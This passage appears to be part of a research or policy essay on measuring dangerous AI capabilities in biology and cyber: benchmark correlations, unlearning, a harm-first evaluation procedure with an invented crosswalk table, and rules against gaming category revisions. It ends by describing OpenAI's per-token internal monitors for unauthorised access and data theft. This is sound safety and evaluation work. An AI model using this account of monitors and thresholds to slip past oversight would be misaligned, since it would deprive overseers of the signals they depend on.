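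Epoch AI reports that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but caused no catastrophe when it was released. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of damage, which also depends on safeguards, defenders and what attackers want. It is weaker evidence that the skill itself was exaggerated, because the Firefox results measured working attacks.

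### Danger scores and general ability

If scores on dangerous tasks followed general ability, a developer could use ordinary benchmarks to decide when to run those tasks. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested how far this holds. It combined models' results on standard benchmarks into one capabilities score, then measured how closely each of many safety benchmarks followed that score. About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. Hazardous knowledge also rose with general capability, though the paper reports this as a negative correlation because it scores that benchmark so that higher means safer.

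The capabilities score had a rank correlation of 0.965 with training compute among base models, which have not been further trained as assistants. Compute could therefore serve as an easy first signal that dangerous knowledge may have grown, although the models were from 2024 and developers now get large gains from later stages of training. The recommendation that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability is still good, because an evaluator who knows that correlation can tell whether a high biology score is higher than expected for a model of that ability.

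The level of danger is harder to infer. *FUSE* (2026) sorts 3,773 knowledge questions, 298 defence scenarios and 200 harmful requests into 18 classes of biological and chemical capability. About 92% of the knowledge questions fall into two classes of general science, while the classes closest to misuse appear mainly among the scenarios and requests. Models scored up to 16.8 percentage points lower on a subset of "enabling" questions than on the whole set. *FUSE* concludes that general scientific proficiency overstates knowledge of how to do something harmful. The subset might just contain harder questions, but a developer that reported only the overall score would still give the wrong impression.

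### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, a technique called unlearning. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) both point out that dangerous and harmless science use much of the same vocabulary and reasoning. Trying to remove the dangerous knowledge can therefore damage the harmless knowledge too. If the model organised its knowledge by harm category, developers could remove one category and leave the rest alone.

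Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this directly. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, using ordinary biology as the knowledge to be removed. In every layer, they reserved a small part of the network for biology, including one of that layer's 32 attention heads. During a special phase of training, biology articles changed only the reserved part. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched that part off so that the model would learn to manage without it. They varied the length of this phase from none of the training to all of it, so the models separated biology from other subjects to different degrees.

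They then applied three standard unlearning methods to each model. For the same amount of forgetting, two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge in the models that separated biology best as in the most entangled model. With the third method, the damage was 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped. The damage was greater in related subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, than in distant ones. The training may have changed other things about the models besides entanglement, and all six models were tiny by current standards.

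Even so, the experiment suggests that developers can partly choose a model's internal groups. A developer that wanted to control biological knowledge could train a model whose internals followed that harm category more closely. This would be harder for a skill like fault-finding, because a model that could use it in only one subject would be much less useful. Developers can also keep a subject separate by filtering the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering was effective and selective for protein models with public parameters, but that its effects might not survive further training by users.

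*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes labelling dangerous knowledge inside the model and teaching the model to refuse questions about it. This method affects neighbouring harmless knowledge less than ordinary refusal training does. Because it changes what the model tends to do without removing the capability, the model would still count as capable when compared with a threshold.

### A procedure that starts from harms

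The following procedure keeps thresholds tied to harms and uses the other groupings to decide what to test:

| Step | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| 1. Define harms and thresholds | Developers and regulators, with governments where the evidence is classified |
| 2. Break each threat model into required skills | Security specialists and biologists |
| 3. Link those skills to score clusters and internal clusters in a crosswalk | Anyone with scores for individual tasks; for internal clusters, someone with the model's activations |
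| 4. Test which mechanisms the skills share | The developer, or outsiders using a model with public parameters |
| 5. Add tests for skills and clusters that the existing ones don't cover | Evaluators, with specialists to judge the danger |
| 6. Revise the categories and keep the record | A named team at the developer, with an outside body to approve changes |

#### Harms, thresholds and skills

According to CSIS, AI may supply some of the resources an actor lacks to cause a harmful outcome. For each threshold, the developer should therefore write down the outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, the obstacle the model removes, and the obstacles that remain. The developer would also record whether the capability helps defenders.

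The alarm should be set below the threshold, because nobody can test a model continuously. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes safety buffers measured in computing power or in months of progress. The right buffer size depends on how fast models improve. A six-month buffer for cyber capabilities would have allowed for a 1.7-fold increase in task length at the rate AISI estimated in November 2025, and a 2.4-fold increase at the rate it estimated three months later.

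For the second step, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), written for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends listing the steps of an attack in order and finding the ones where attackers most often get stuck. ExploitBench splits a single part of an attack into 16 capabilities at five levels, and a program checks each capability separately. Cheng and colleagues report that every model tested could trigger the known flaws, but most got no further than the early levels. A single pass-or-fail score would not have shown how close a model was to the next level.

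#### The crosswalk

A crosswalk shows how strongly each skill in a threat model draws on each cluster. The numbers in this invented example are impact scores like Kim and colleagues', so 0.50 means that ablating a cluster's main components costs the model half of its advantage over guessing, after a correction for general damage:

| Skill | Harm category | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling published laboratory methods | Biology | 0.50 | 0.05 |
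| Finding out why a procedure failed | Biology | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Recognising a known software flaw | Cyber | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Tracing a fault through a program | Cyber | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Deceiving an employee | Cyber | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Group Y has large numbers under both harms, so evaluators should test for both when ordinary debugging improves. Deceiving an employee has small numbers throughout, so evaluators can learn little about it from either cluster and need to test it separately.

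Without access to a model's internals, an evaluator has to fill in the table by judgement. The Frontier Model Forum suggests linking threat models to benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. SWE-bench results are reasonable evidence of skill at tracing faults but weaker evidence of skill at attacks, because the benchmark includes no security projects. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has a language model judge what success at a benchmark task implies about other abilities, and tells it that uncertainty grows with distance from the benchmark. Such estimates are useful for a first draft, but evaluators should mark them as estimates and replace them with measurements when they have them.

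Ablation isn't enough for the fourth step, because improving the parts a skill depends on may not help if something else is limiting it. A model could depend on group Y for laboratory troubleshooting and still fail because it knew too little biology. The developer should also check whether training a copy on debugging improves its laboratory advice. Outsiders can try this on models with public parameters, but the results are only predictions about a closed model. According to AISI, models with public parameters recently matched the cyber skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

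In the fifth step, evaluators examine clusters that match no skill in any threat model, including gaps in coverage that sparse autoencoders reveal. They can't investigate all of them, so they could start with the clusters where the model has improved most over its predecessor, write some new tasks for each, and ask specialists whether success on them would remove an obstacle to serious harm. If so, the developer creates a new threat model and returns to the first step.

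#### Revising categories without losing the record

Changing a category can change its score even when the model stays the same. In the example, the biology average was 0.60 before training. If an evaluator replaced one of the two quizzes with a third troubleshooting task, the average would fall to 0.45, and someone comparing the two averages would conclude that the model had become safer.

Evaluators can fix this by storing results for each task, not just each category, along with the exact model version, tools and computing budget. They can then recalculate old averages under the new categories. When they add new tasks, they should also test a few older models on them, as Anthropic did when it ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the new benchmarks. The exact version matters because a later copy of Mythos Preview, which was not a new release, completed a simulated attack that no model had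 finished before.

AISI kept its token limit at 2.5 million so that it could compare new models with old ones, knowing that this understated what the new ones could do. Testing at both the old limit and a higher one for a while is more expensive, but it lets evaluators preserve the old trend and base decisions on the more realistic figure.

Some rules should also prevent a developer from avoiding an obligation by changing its categories. If it splits a category, each part should keep the stricter safeguards until tests show they are unnecessary. It should not redraw a category between testing a model and deciding whether to release it, unless the change makes the rules stricter. When it drops a category, it should keep running a few of the old tests, because the category may return, as persuasion did at OpenAI.

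### Starting from the internals instead

An evaluator could reverse the order by first clustering a model's internal activity, then asking specialists what harm each stable cluster could cause. This might find capabilities that a search starting from known threats would miss.

But it would be slow. The dictionary that Bohacek and colleagues used for Llama had about 65,500 features. At five minutes each, a specialist would need almost 5,500 hours to review them, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. Grouping the features would reduce the number to review, but could put harmless and dangerous ones together. OpenAI had only a few days between its tests of Astra and its decision to tighten security. It could act that quickly because it had defined the harm and the threshold in advance.

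The evaluator would also end up doing the first two steps of the other procedure after the model existed. A developer that starts from harms has to remeasure the crosswalk, but its thresholds remain in force in the meantime. If the interpretability work fails altogether, that developer can still test each dangerous skill directly, whereas one that starts from internals would have no categories to test.

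Developers can also define a danger first and then look for evidence of it inside a model. OpenAI now runs detectors on its models' internal activity for every token they produce during monitored work, looking for conduct such as unauthorised access and data theft. It passes anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the whole monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.
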